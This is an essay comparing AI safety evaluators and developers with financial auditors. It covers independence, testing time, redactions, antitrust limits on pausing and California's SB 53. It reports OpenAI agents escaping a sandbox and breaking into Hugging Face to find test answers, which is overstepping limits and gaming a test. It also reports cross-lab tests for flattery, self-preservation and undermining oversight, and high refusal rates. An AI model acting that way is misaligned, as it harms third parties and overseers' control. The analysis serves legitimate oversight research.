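Apollo Research thinks evaluators deserve fair pay and generally asks the parties it works for to pay the market rate (*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, 2025). It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, and it keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from that company's evaluation. These rules are sensible, but accountants had them too. Although Andersen's fee did not depend on giving Enron a clean opinion, it did depend on Enron hiring Andersen again the next year, and Apollo's clients can also choose whether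 to rehire Apollo.

Evaluators and AI developers are also tied through their staff. METR's founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, wrote that the organisation has to compete with developers for staff, because checking their safety arguments takes people who could otherwise work for them. Both therefore recruit from the same small group. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks METR's staff would probably have to recuse themselves from work on Anthropic under the independence rules for accountants.

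Gyges answers the title's question with a flat no, since METR is also small and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. The point about authority is right. The comparison with accountants is less damaging than it sounds, because accountants had detailed independence rules, yet PricewaterhouseCoopers broke them thousands of times and clients still paid their auditors. METR is more financially independent of the developers than any audit firm is of its clients, though it probably has closer social ties to the developers than auditors have to their clients.

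### Three working days

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the published figures on how long evaluators get before a release. An AI model did most of the research and a person spot-checked it, so the list may contain errors. METR had an early version of GPT-4.5 for seven days. The longest clear case among recent models is GPT-5, which METR received four weeks before its release in August 2025. For Claude Opus 4.6, six months later, the UK institute had three working days.

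Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such evaluations. Longer tests tie up the developer's staff and can delay a release, so developers have a reason to keep tests short.

Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. Apollo deserves credit for this, since a weaker evaluator might have written something reassuring. Anthropic reported that Apollo had declined and released the model anyway. The SEC would not have accepted annual accounts from a public company whose auditor declined to give an opinion.

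Evaluators who work inside the company can avoid some of this rush. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that METR staff had started to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six of them now have company equipment and workspace. They can follow the work between releases, when a developer may already be using its strongest models internally.

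OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match this. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the agreements gave them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

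### What METR could publish

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement. METR (2026) stated at the top of its summary that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. For an earlier OpenAI evaluation, METR said the two sides had informally agreed that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions as a result of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

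Anthropic's terms are better. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the company has no veto over METR's conclusions. Anthropic can remove confidential details, but METR can then disclose the removal and say whether any finding depended on the missing details.

METR has used its freedom to criticise. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February Risk Report that argued Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The argument rested partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

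METR found the evidence in the report inadequate. It still agreed with the conclusion, because by May it had tested the model itself and had seen no public reports of the model automating research in any important field. METR also published two versions of its review, one of the report as it first received it and one that accounted for Anthropic's planned corrections. Anyone can compare the two, which outsiders could not do with the drafts that accounting firms saw under peer review.

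A more serious case followed in the autumn. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same report. Its central estimate was just under two, and it thought this more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

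The difference matters because doubling the pace of progress is one way to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. METR published its findings on 5 November, and five days later Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. METR may have had nothing to do with the timing, but the public learned that the two versions differed only because an outsider could read both.

The public learned little about the evidence, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

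An ordinary audit gives investors a conclusion without the evidence, because no auditor publishes its working papers. Investors can rely on the opinion, up to a point, because they can sue the auditor and the PCAOB can read its files. Nobody has a comparable right to check METR's work, so readers have to trust both METR's judgement and Anthropic's explanation of why each redaction was necessary.

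METR in turn has had to trust Anthropic. METR's evaluators read unredacted drafts and other internal material for their *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and Anthropic answered their questions. They had to assume that many of the answers were given in good faith, and acknowledged that their methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review. Employee-like access should make deception harder, since six people in the building can check what the developer tells them against what they see.

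These reviews still depend on Anthropic's willingness to have them. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that, when the August report came out, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of it. METR reviewed parts of the report anyway.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

AI developers came closest to the accountants' peer review in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Both published their findings on 27 August.

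Anthropic tested four OpenAI models for flattery, willingness to help with misuse, attempts at self-preservation and the ability to undermine oversight. It found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to cooperate with simulated misuse, such as requests for help with dangerous weapons. Every model except o3 showed some tendency to flatter users.

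OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but some tricks for getting around safeguards worked better on them than on OpenAI's reasoning models. On questions designed to provoke false statements, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time. OpenAI's models refused much less often but made more mistakes.

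In some ways this was better than peer review. Each company published detailed results, including embarrassing ones about its own products, whereas an accounting firm's public file contained a short report and two letters. Neither company paid the other. The companies were also direct competitors, and Hilary and Lennox found that competitors were stricter reviewers.

But the exercise covered much less than accounting peer review. Accounting reviewers examined how a firm worked, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's products already on sale and did not look at how the other decides whether a model is safe to release. Neither could require the other to fix anything, and no equivalent of the Public Oversight Board attended. The AICPA had also banned this kind of reciprocal review between accounting firms.

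It is hard to tell whether that made either company gentler. Anthropic's praise for o3 could be courtesy, but it could also be an honest result that Anthropic had no commercial reason to publish. Either way, the arrangement was fragile. While the two companies were preparing their findings, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, though it said it would still allow access for safety tests.

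### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company depends on what employees are willing to tell it. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. One of them said he was dismissed because of his contact with METR.

In July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said that "talking to METR" was his job and that nobody gave him more detail.

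Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. They also feared that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals had discouraged other employees from disagreeing openly about safety.

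OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what information the researchers had mishandled.

Outsiders can't settle this dispute from what the two sides have published. Both accounts may be partly true, because someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more eagerly when the disclosure is awkward. If OpenAI is right, it had good reason to act, since evaluators' access depends on everyone handling secrets properly. Even then, an employee who doesn't know which conversation Korbak lost his job over may decide to tell METR as little as possible.

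Auditors have some protection against this. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act made it illegal for a company's officers to coerce or mislead its auditor, and protected employees of public companies who report fraud. METR had whatever rights OpenAI had agreed to give it. But the dispute did not end its relationship with OpenAI. Two weeks later METR published a critical review of how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents, and it was among the assessors OpenAI signed up in November.

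### Security and trade secrets

Developers give two main reasons for limiting what outsiders see and publish. Some information could help criminals or hostile states, and some, such as how much computing power a company uses and how it trains its models, could help competitors.

Giving outside reviewers access creates a real security risk, because a reviewer who learns where a developer's defences are weak becomes a target. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. METR has had two incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

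Other industries have ways to manage this risk, and Homewood and colleagues list several of them. A company can vet reviewers as it vets employees, log every file they open, and make them read the most sensitive papers in a supervised room. Evaluators can take precautions too. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and its staff refer to unreleased models only by codename (METR 2026). Giving evaluators the developer's own computers, as Anthropic has done, should also keep files from leaving the building. These precautions make it hard to justify denying a vetted evaluator all access. Security also can't explain why the UK institute had only three days with a model, because an evaluator could leak a secret as easily on the third day as on the twentieth.

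Trade secrets are a better reason for redacting reports than for refusing access, because auditors routinely see their clients' secrets and are bound to keep them. Anthropic described its redactions in METR's October assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". These redactions may well serve the public, if faster competitors would make the race more dangerous. They also serve Anthropic, and outsiders can't tell which motive was behind them.

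The large audit firms had similarly mixed motives when they withheld documents from the Public Oversight Board, and Congress responded by giving the PCAOB the power to demand documents and making its files confidential. AI developers could have a similar bargain, in which a body they don't control reads everything and rules on each redaction. METR can describe what Anthropic has redacted but cannot overrule the redactions.

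### Proposals for proper audits

Several groups have proposed making these voluntary arrangements more like financial auditing. The most detailed plan, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), proposes that auditors check developers' claims and judge their practices against outside standards. Audits would cover the whole company, not only the models it sells. They would expire when the facts behind them changed, since a new version of a model can make a report misleading within days.

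The plan grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much confidence they justify. At the first level, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the second, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and assess risks across the company. At the fourth, they could rule out any significant deception by the developer. Nobody yet knows how to do an audit at the third or fourth level, so the immediate goal for the leading developers is the second. METR's position inside Anthropic seems to be a step towards that level.

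Such a scale would make it harder to read too much into a clean report, as clients and investors could easily have done with peer reviews.

Brundage and colleagues base their proposed independence rules largely on financial auditing. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to developers, work under standard terms that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before taking a job with a company they had audited. People moving from developers to auditors would also have to wait. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve the nonprofit's standards.

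This would fix many of the faults of peer review, but the developer would normally still pay. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the danger and want people to "urgently" explore other ways of paying, but they don't settle on one. Their long list of contributors includes three people from METR and two from Apollo Research, who would be among the auditors under such a system. Like the accountants in 1977, they know the work better than almost anyone, which is a reason to consult them, but their stake in the rules is a reason to have someone else write the final version.

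Homewood and colleagues propose something more modest, a review of whether a developer follows its own safety framework. They describe three versions:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluator | A Big Four firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Documents on how the company governs itself | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also technical systems and code |
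| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| Consequence of failing | None | Some actions wait until the company complies in a few key areas | Some actions wait until the company complies in key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The comprehensive version would be an improvement, since outsiders often can't tell whether a company has kept its promises. The minimalist version could do harm, because a developer could announce that one of the world's largest accounting firms had reviewed its safety practices, without saying what the firm had found. Homewood and colleagues themselves warn that an inaccurate review could create a false sense of security.

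Even a thorough compliance review checks only whether a developer followed its own framework, not whether the framework is adequate. Price Waterhouse had largely followed its profession's rules when it missed the fraud at McKesson & Robbins. A developer that relaxes a rule before a review can pass it honestly. The developer also hires and pays the reviewer, so this proposal does not solve the payment problem.

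*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), by David Manheim and colleagues, argues that fixed auditing standards would quickly fall behind the technology and proposes a permanent board to keep revising them. Financial auditing has had such boards for decades, but when the largest firms held most of the seats, the profession was in effect revising its own rules. A standards board also would not change who pays the auditor.

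The two working solutions to the payment problem are the donations that fund METR and the compulsory fees that fund the PCAOB. Donations have let METR refuse developers' money, but they depend on donors staying interested and may not cover deep audits of every frontier developer every year. A levy on developers could fund an independent body that assigned evaluators to them. The developers would still be paying, but none of them could reward a lenient evaluator or drop a strict one. The levy would have to be compulsory, because otherwise a developer that disliked a report could stop paying.

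## Commercial pressure on AI developers, and how they differ from auditors

Even an evaluator with full access can only report what it finds. The developer still decides whether to hold a model back, and holding it back costs money. The formula for an auditor tempted to give in to a client also applies to a developer whose safety promise requires a delay. Breaking the promise pays if *D* > *p* × *L*, where *D* is the cost of the delay and, as before, *p* is the chance of exposure and *L* is the loss from it.

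### What a delay costs

Anthropic published its finances when it listed its shares in November 2026. Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026) reports revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of the year, about thirteen times as much as a year earlier. That averages roughly $850 million a week. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced a training delay of at least six weeks. At the average rate, Anthropic's revenue over six weeks would be about $5.1 billion.

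The delay will cost Anthropic less than that, because its existing models stay on sale. The bigger danger is that customers will switch to a rival's better model and not come back. Lotz reported that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". Six weeks is about half the lead of a company three months ahead of its rivals.

A company that delays a release can also lose investors. Mark, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a developer that releases late may lose the funding it needs to buy computing power for its next model. Anthropic made a net loss of $104 billion in the same nine months. Some of that may be accounting charges, since *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) says the company had two profitable quarters in a row. The listing raised a record $81.34 billion, so Anthropic is unlikely to run out of money soon, but it now has public shareholders who can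 sell if a model is late.

OpenAI said that tighter security during training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

### What a broken promise costs

Losing staff would probably hurt an AI developer more than any other loss. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Those companies then become much more interested in the practice. A developer known for breaking promises would presumably lose recruits for the same reason. In September 2026 an Anthropic employee resigned over safety, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026).

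Customers and investors have shown less sign of caring. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, and its revenue kept growing rapidly. The day after critics published their statement on 18 November calling it unsafe, its shares opened at $111.50, a third above the offer price, before falling back to about $100. Sales and shares might have done even better if Anthropic had kept its promise, and withdrawing a promise openly is different from breaking it in secret. Still, these figures give a developer little reason to fear the market's reaction.

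Lawsuits could add to the loss if a carelessly released model hurts someone, and California's attorney general can seek civil penalties under the state's AI safety law.

The table applies the formula to a six-week delay at a company with Anthropic's revenue. It uses two invented figures for the losses from exposure, $5 billion if some staff and customers leave and $50 billion if a scandal drives away most of them.

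| Effect of the delay | Cost | Break-even chance of exposure, $5bn loss | Break-even chance of exposure, $50bn loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company loses a tenth of its revenue for six weeks | $0.5bn | 10% | 1% |
| Customers switch, and it loses a tenth of a year's revenue | $4.4bn | 88% | 9% |

If customers switch and exposure does only moderate damage, breaking the promise pays unless exposure is almost certain. If a scandal would ruin the company, even a small chance of exposure is enough to make it wait. Using revenue instead of profit overstates the cost of a delay, but using a nine-month average understates it because the company was growing quickly.

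A developer can also withdraw its safety promise publicly, an option Andersen lacked. Doing so leaves no hidden breach to expose, but it draws criticism, which Anthropic has so far been able to withstand.

The conflict between Andersen's lead partner on Enron and the rest of his firm probably has no close parallel at an AI developer, where the chief executive decides on major releases and answers for the whole company's results. The larger conflict is between the company and everyone else. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of misaligned AI agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A company cannot lose more than it is worth, so beyond some level of harm *L* stops rising.

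### Why developers say they cannot slow down alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the developers' problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Every developer might prefer that all of them slow down, but each carries on because it can take the lead if its rivals slow down and would fall behind if it stopped and they didn't. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the American government to support an international way to slow development.

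Anthropic argued in June that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider discussion the world needs. In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking every developer to pause for six months, and none did. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that this was because no company could be confident that the others would follow.

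The argument is convincing for a long pause but not for a short one. Anthropic has unilaterally delayed a training run. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks on models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run of that training on hold. A Google DeepMind employee quoted in the article thought only the leaders were in a position to ease off, and asked whether xAI would ever slow down voluntarily.

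Critics doubt that such short delays achieve much. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was nearly speechless at Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research. In his optimistic case, AI systems would need six more generations of self-improvement to reach the most dangerous capabilities, so the waits would add 84 days in total. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. If he is right, even an agreement among all American developers would not be enough to make the risk that small.

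### The law against slowing down together

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. But they treat some, including agreements to limit output, as illegal whatever the justification. A joint pause would be an agreement among competing AI developers to stop developing and releasing products, so a court might treat it the same way.

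Felstead uses a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show how the risk depends on the design. Under this scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and the other developers pause work on similar models. They resume work once they have dealt with the danger.

Companies that each decide for themselves whether to pause face little legal risk, because there is no agreement, but the risk is high if they sign a contract to pause. Separate contracts with the same auditor would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still stop another's work. A pause is more likely to hold if companies commit to it, check on one another and punish cheating, but these steps are also evidence of an agreement that may be illegal.

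Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lower the quality of their work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more receptive to a safety argument from AI developers, since the potential harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

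Subscribers to AI services sued almost as soon as the companies discussed slowing down. On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for coordination, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action in California. They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of their subscriptions. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down by itself but object to "collective restraint".

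Four executives saying similar things in public is weak evidence of an agreement, since none of them promised the others anything by doing so. But even if the suit fails, it may discourage private talks about a real agreement.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption to start work (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Senators had already tried to put a narrow exemption for AI companies into the annual defence bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026).

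The Trump administration was hostile to an antitrust exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption. But companies can consistently want both. Felstead notes that a law requiring every developer to stop at a given threshold would largely remove the antitrust problem, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy. An exemption could fill the gap until Congress passes such a law. The better objection is that an exemption would let the companies write the terms.

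In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether AI developers need special protection to slow down together. Most of the experts who replied in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. For example, companies could describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. One expert warned of a "long history" of industries using safety as a cover for rules that restrict competition. Another thought developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives, and wanted regulation in advance instead.

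Antitrust law is much less of an obstacle to common safety standards than to a joint pause. Accountants shared auditing standards for decades, and those standards governed how firms did audits, not how many they sold. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also argues that developers have more room to work together on safety than one might assume from the debate over a waiver. Antitrust law therefore does not explain why developers still lack common tests, though it may explain why they have not agreed to pause.

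### How AI developers differ from auditors

A developer vouches for its own product, so it is less independent than an auditor and profits directly from a favourable verdict. It also has less to lose from a broken promise. An audit firm sells little except its credibility, so most of Andersen's clients left once an indictment had ruined its reputation. A developer's customers can still use its model to write code after the company has broken a promise. Developers do have commercial reasons to prevent some failures, because customers don't want a model that ignores instructions or leaks their data, but they have much weaker commercial reasons to prevent harm to people who are not customers.

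Auditors also had more to lose from their government than AI developers do. Federal law required public companies to buy audits, and only licensed accountants could sell them. Congress had guaranteed the profession this work and could threaten to take it over. The SEC Practice Section could also expel a firm, though it rarely did. AI developers don't need a licence or membership in a professional body to operate.

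The Frontier Model Forum is AI's closest equivalent to the Section. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes safety advice, supports research and helps its members share information about threats. It cannot compel members to follow its advice, and a company that left could go on releasing models. It is weaker than the Section, whose members at least had to let another firm inspect them.

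Mark proposes a stronger body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. Each developer would have a seat on its board, alongside independent directors approved by a government agency. Developers would pay for the body, and it could require outside experts to test models before release. Mark admits that the industry might capture it, but thinks companies already influence policy through private lobbying and that their influence here would at least be public. Government supervision would be a real improvement on the Forum, but the body's independence from the companies that fund it and help run it would depend on how willing the agency was to step in.

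Having only a few leading developers should help self-regulation, because each can watch the others closely, but self-regulation failed in auditing even though a few firms dominated it too. More importantly, auditors faced no competition from outside the system. A company listed in New York could not escape American rules by hiring an unregulated auditor abroad, whereas AI customers can use foreign models or open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, described open models, many of them Chinese, as only months behind the best closed ones. Competition from these models weakens voluntary restraint and would also weaken an American law.

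AI has no settled technical standards. Auditors could disagree about a valuation, but after 1939 everyone knew they were supposed to check the inventory. There is no agreed test that proves a powerful model is safe. This is a good reason to be careful about writing detailed rules into law, and it favours letting developers experiment. It also leaves developers a lot of room to make honest mistakes in their own favour. The auditors in Bazerman's experiment showed a similar bias towards a client who was only imaginary, and a developer's staff may own shares in the company, which would give them a real financial stake.

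AI developers differ from auditors most in the harm their failures could cause. Enron's investors lost money, and they could sue. A severe AI accident could hurt people everywhere, including the developer's own executives and their families, which gives those executives a personal reason for caution that Andersen's partners never had. That reason weakens if they believe a less careful rival will cause the disaster anyway. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the damage was done, and the world might not be able to recover from an AI disaster as it did from the accounting scandals.

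Most of these differences make self-regulation less likely to work for AI than for auditing. The main exceptions are customers' demand for reliable products and developers' fear of an accident.

### Founders who fear their own product

The best argument that accounting is a misleading guide rests on that fear. Amodei was working on AI risk by 2016, before Anthropic existed. He says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He wants the law to require outside testing and limit the pace of development, and he opposes weakening developers' liability for harm or stopping states from passing stricter rules. A company that wanted regulation only for protection would be unlikely to ask for all this. Developers also face much closer public scrutiny than auditors did before Enron, and their employees campaign for a slowdown.

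In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf is willing to suppose that the concern is genuine but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the listing. Amodei had compared evaluators inside AI companies to supervisors inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them. The nuclear industry's record supports him, since its institute could rely on a regulator with the power to shut down reactors.

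Mowshowitz (2026) accepts in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when doing so hurts the company, but says that at other times it doesn't. He also worries that by staying in front to set a good example, Anthropic pushes its rivals to build dangerous systems faster.

Good motives have some value, and they probably explain why Anthropic delayed a training run when no incident had forced it to. But Colonel Carter also cited his profession's conscience as a safeguard before the Senate in 1933, and the system that followed failed even though many auditors were honest. Anthropic has also just gained many shareholders, and a company's motives can change when it gets new managers or shareholders.

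### OpenAI and California's law

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against in 2025. SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it had not required OpenAI to disclose its models' break-in at Hugging Face a month earlier. OpenAI wanted the law to make developers monitor models for such behaviour during training and testing, and strengthen security throughout development.

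Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra cost could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors. OpenAI had made much the same argument when it wanted fewer state rules, warning that large firms can absorb compliance costs but new ones often can't. The Trump administration took a similar view of the industry's antitrust request, according to the title of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

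The suspicion is reasonable, but California's rules would at first do little to shield large developers from competition. The requirement to publish a framework applies to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, which excludes nearly all start-ups. Kimura worries mainly about what would happen if the stricter rules later spread to smaller companies. He also thought the protections might be necessary as well as convenient for OpenAI. A rule that suits the biggest companies can still be a good one. Large audit firms favoured compulsory peer review, and the best evidence that it worked comes from small firms, which had opposed it.

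The content of OpenAI's proposal is a better guide than the company's motives. It covered the kind of incident OpenAI had just suffered, but barely addressed who should decide whether a model is safe to release. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, noted that some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier. OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor its models during training if California left the law unchanged.

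## The Hugging Face intrusion and the move from promises to law

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. This is the closest AI developers have come to an accounting scandal, so it gives an early indication of whether a scandal will turn their promises into law, as Enron and WorldCom did for auditors, and whether that law will carry penalties large enough to matter.

### What SB 53 made compulsory

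California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. According to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, the state also receives assessments of the catastrophic risk posed by models that a developer uses only internally.

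According to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but must tell law enforcement within 24 hours if the danger is imminent. The law also protects employees who report certain risks or breaches. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

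*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains the reasoning behind the law. Developers have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, and gives public bodies some power to check it. Disclosure is meant to supply the facts for better rules later, since legislating too early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave people unprotected.

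This is stricter than the accountants' bargain of 1977, when a firm could escape the rules by staying out of the SEC Practice Section. A large AI developer can't opt out of SB 53, and if it breaks its own framework it now breaks the law. But the developer still writes that framework, so it is fairly safe if it covers the required subjects and promises little, and can end up in court if it promises a lot and falls short. Eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. It gave reasons other than legal risk, and those may well be the true ones, but any developer's lawyers now have a reason to advise against firm promises.

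The penalty is small. Anthropic's revenue averaged $1 million about every twelve minutes in the first nine months of 2026. The cheapest six-week delay in the earlier calculation cost $0.5 billion. If exposure were certain and fines were the only loss, the state would still have to prove about 500 separate violations before waiting became cheaper than breaking the promise. A court ruling would also damage a developer's reputation and help anyone else suing it, so the total loss would be larger, but little of it would come from SB 53's fines.

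New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which Ziosi credits to California's example. Illinois went further with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, which requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*).

### Two and a half days in July

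That same month, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and at least one more capable, unreleased model could hack. To measure their full ability, it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computer systems. It ran them in a test environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face.

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports OpenAI's explanation that the models inferred Hugging Face might be storing the answers to their test and went looking for them. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to attack a real company.

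Early reports described an attack lasting a matter of hours, but California's later complaint, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), describes an intrusion of roughly two and a half days involving about 700 AI agents. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions and found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

The damage was modest, but OpenAI had not noticed the attack. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Days after Hugging Face had shut it down, OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own test, and it announced this on 21 July. Hugging Face is a technology company with the staff to catch an intruder and the standing to publicise an attack, but a school or a small hospital might have done neither.

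### Why OpenAI did not have to report it

According to KQED, SB 53 requires reports only of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The law defines catastrophic harm as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face intrusion, which involved five datasets, fell far below that threshold.

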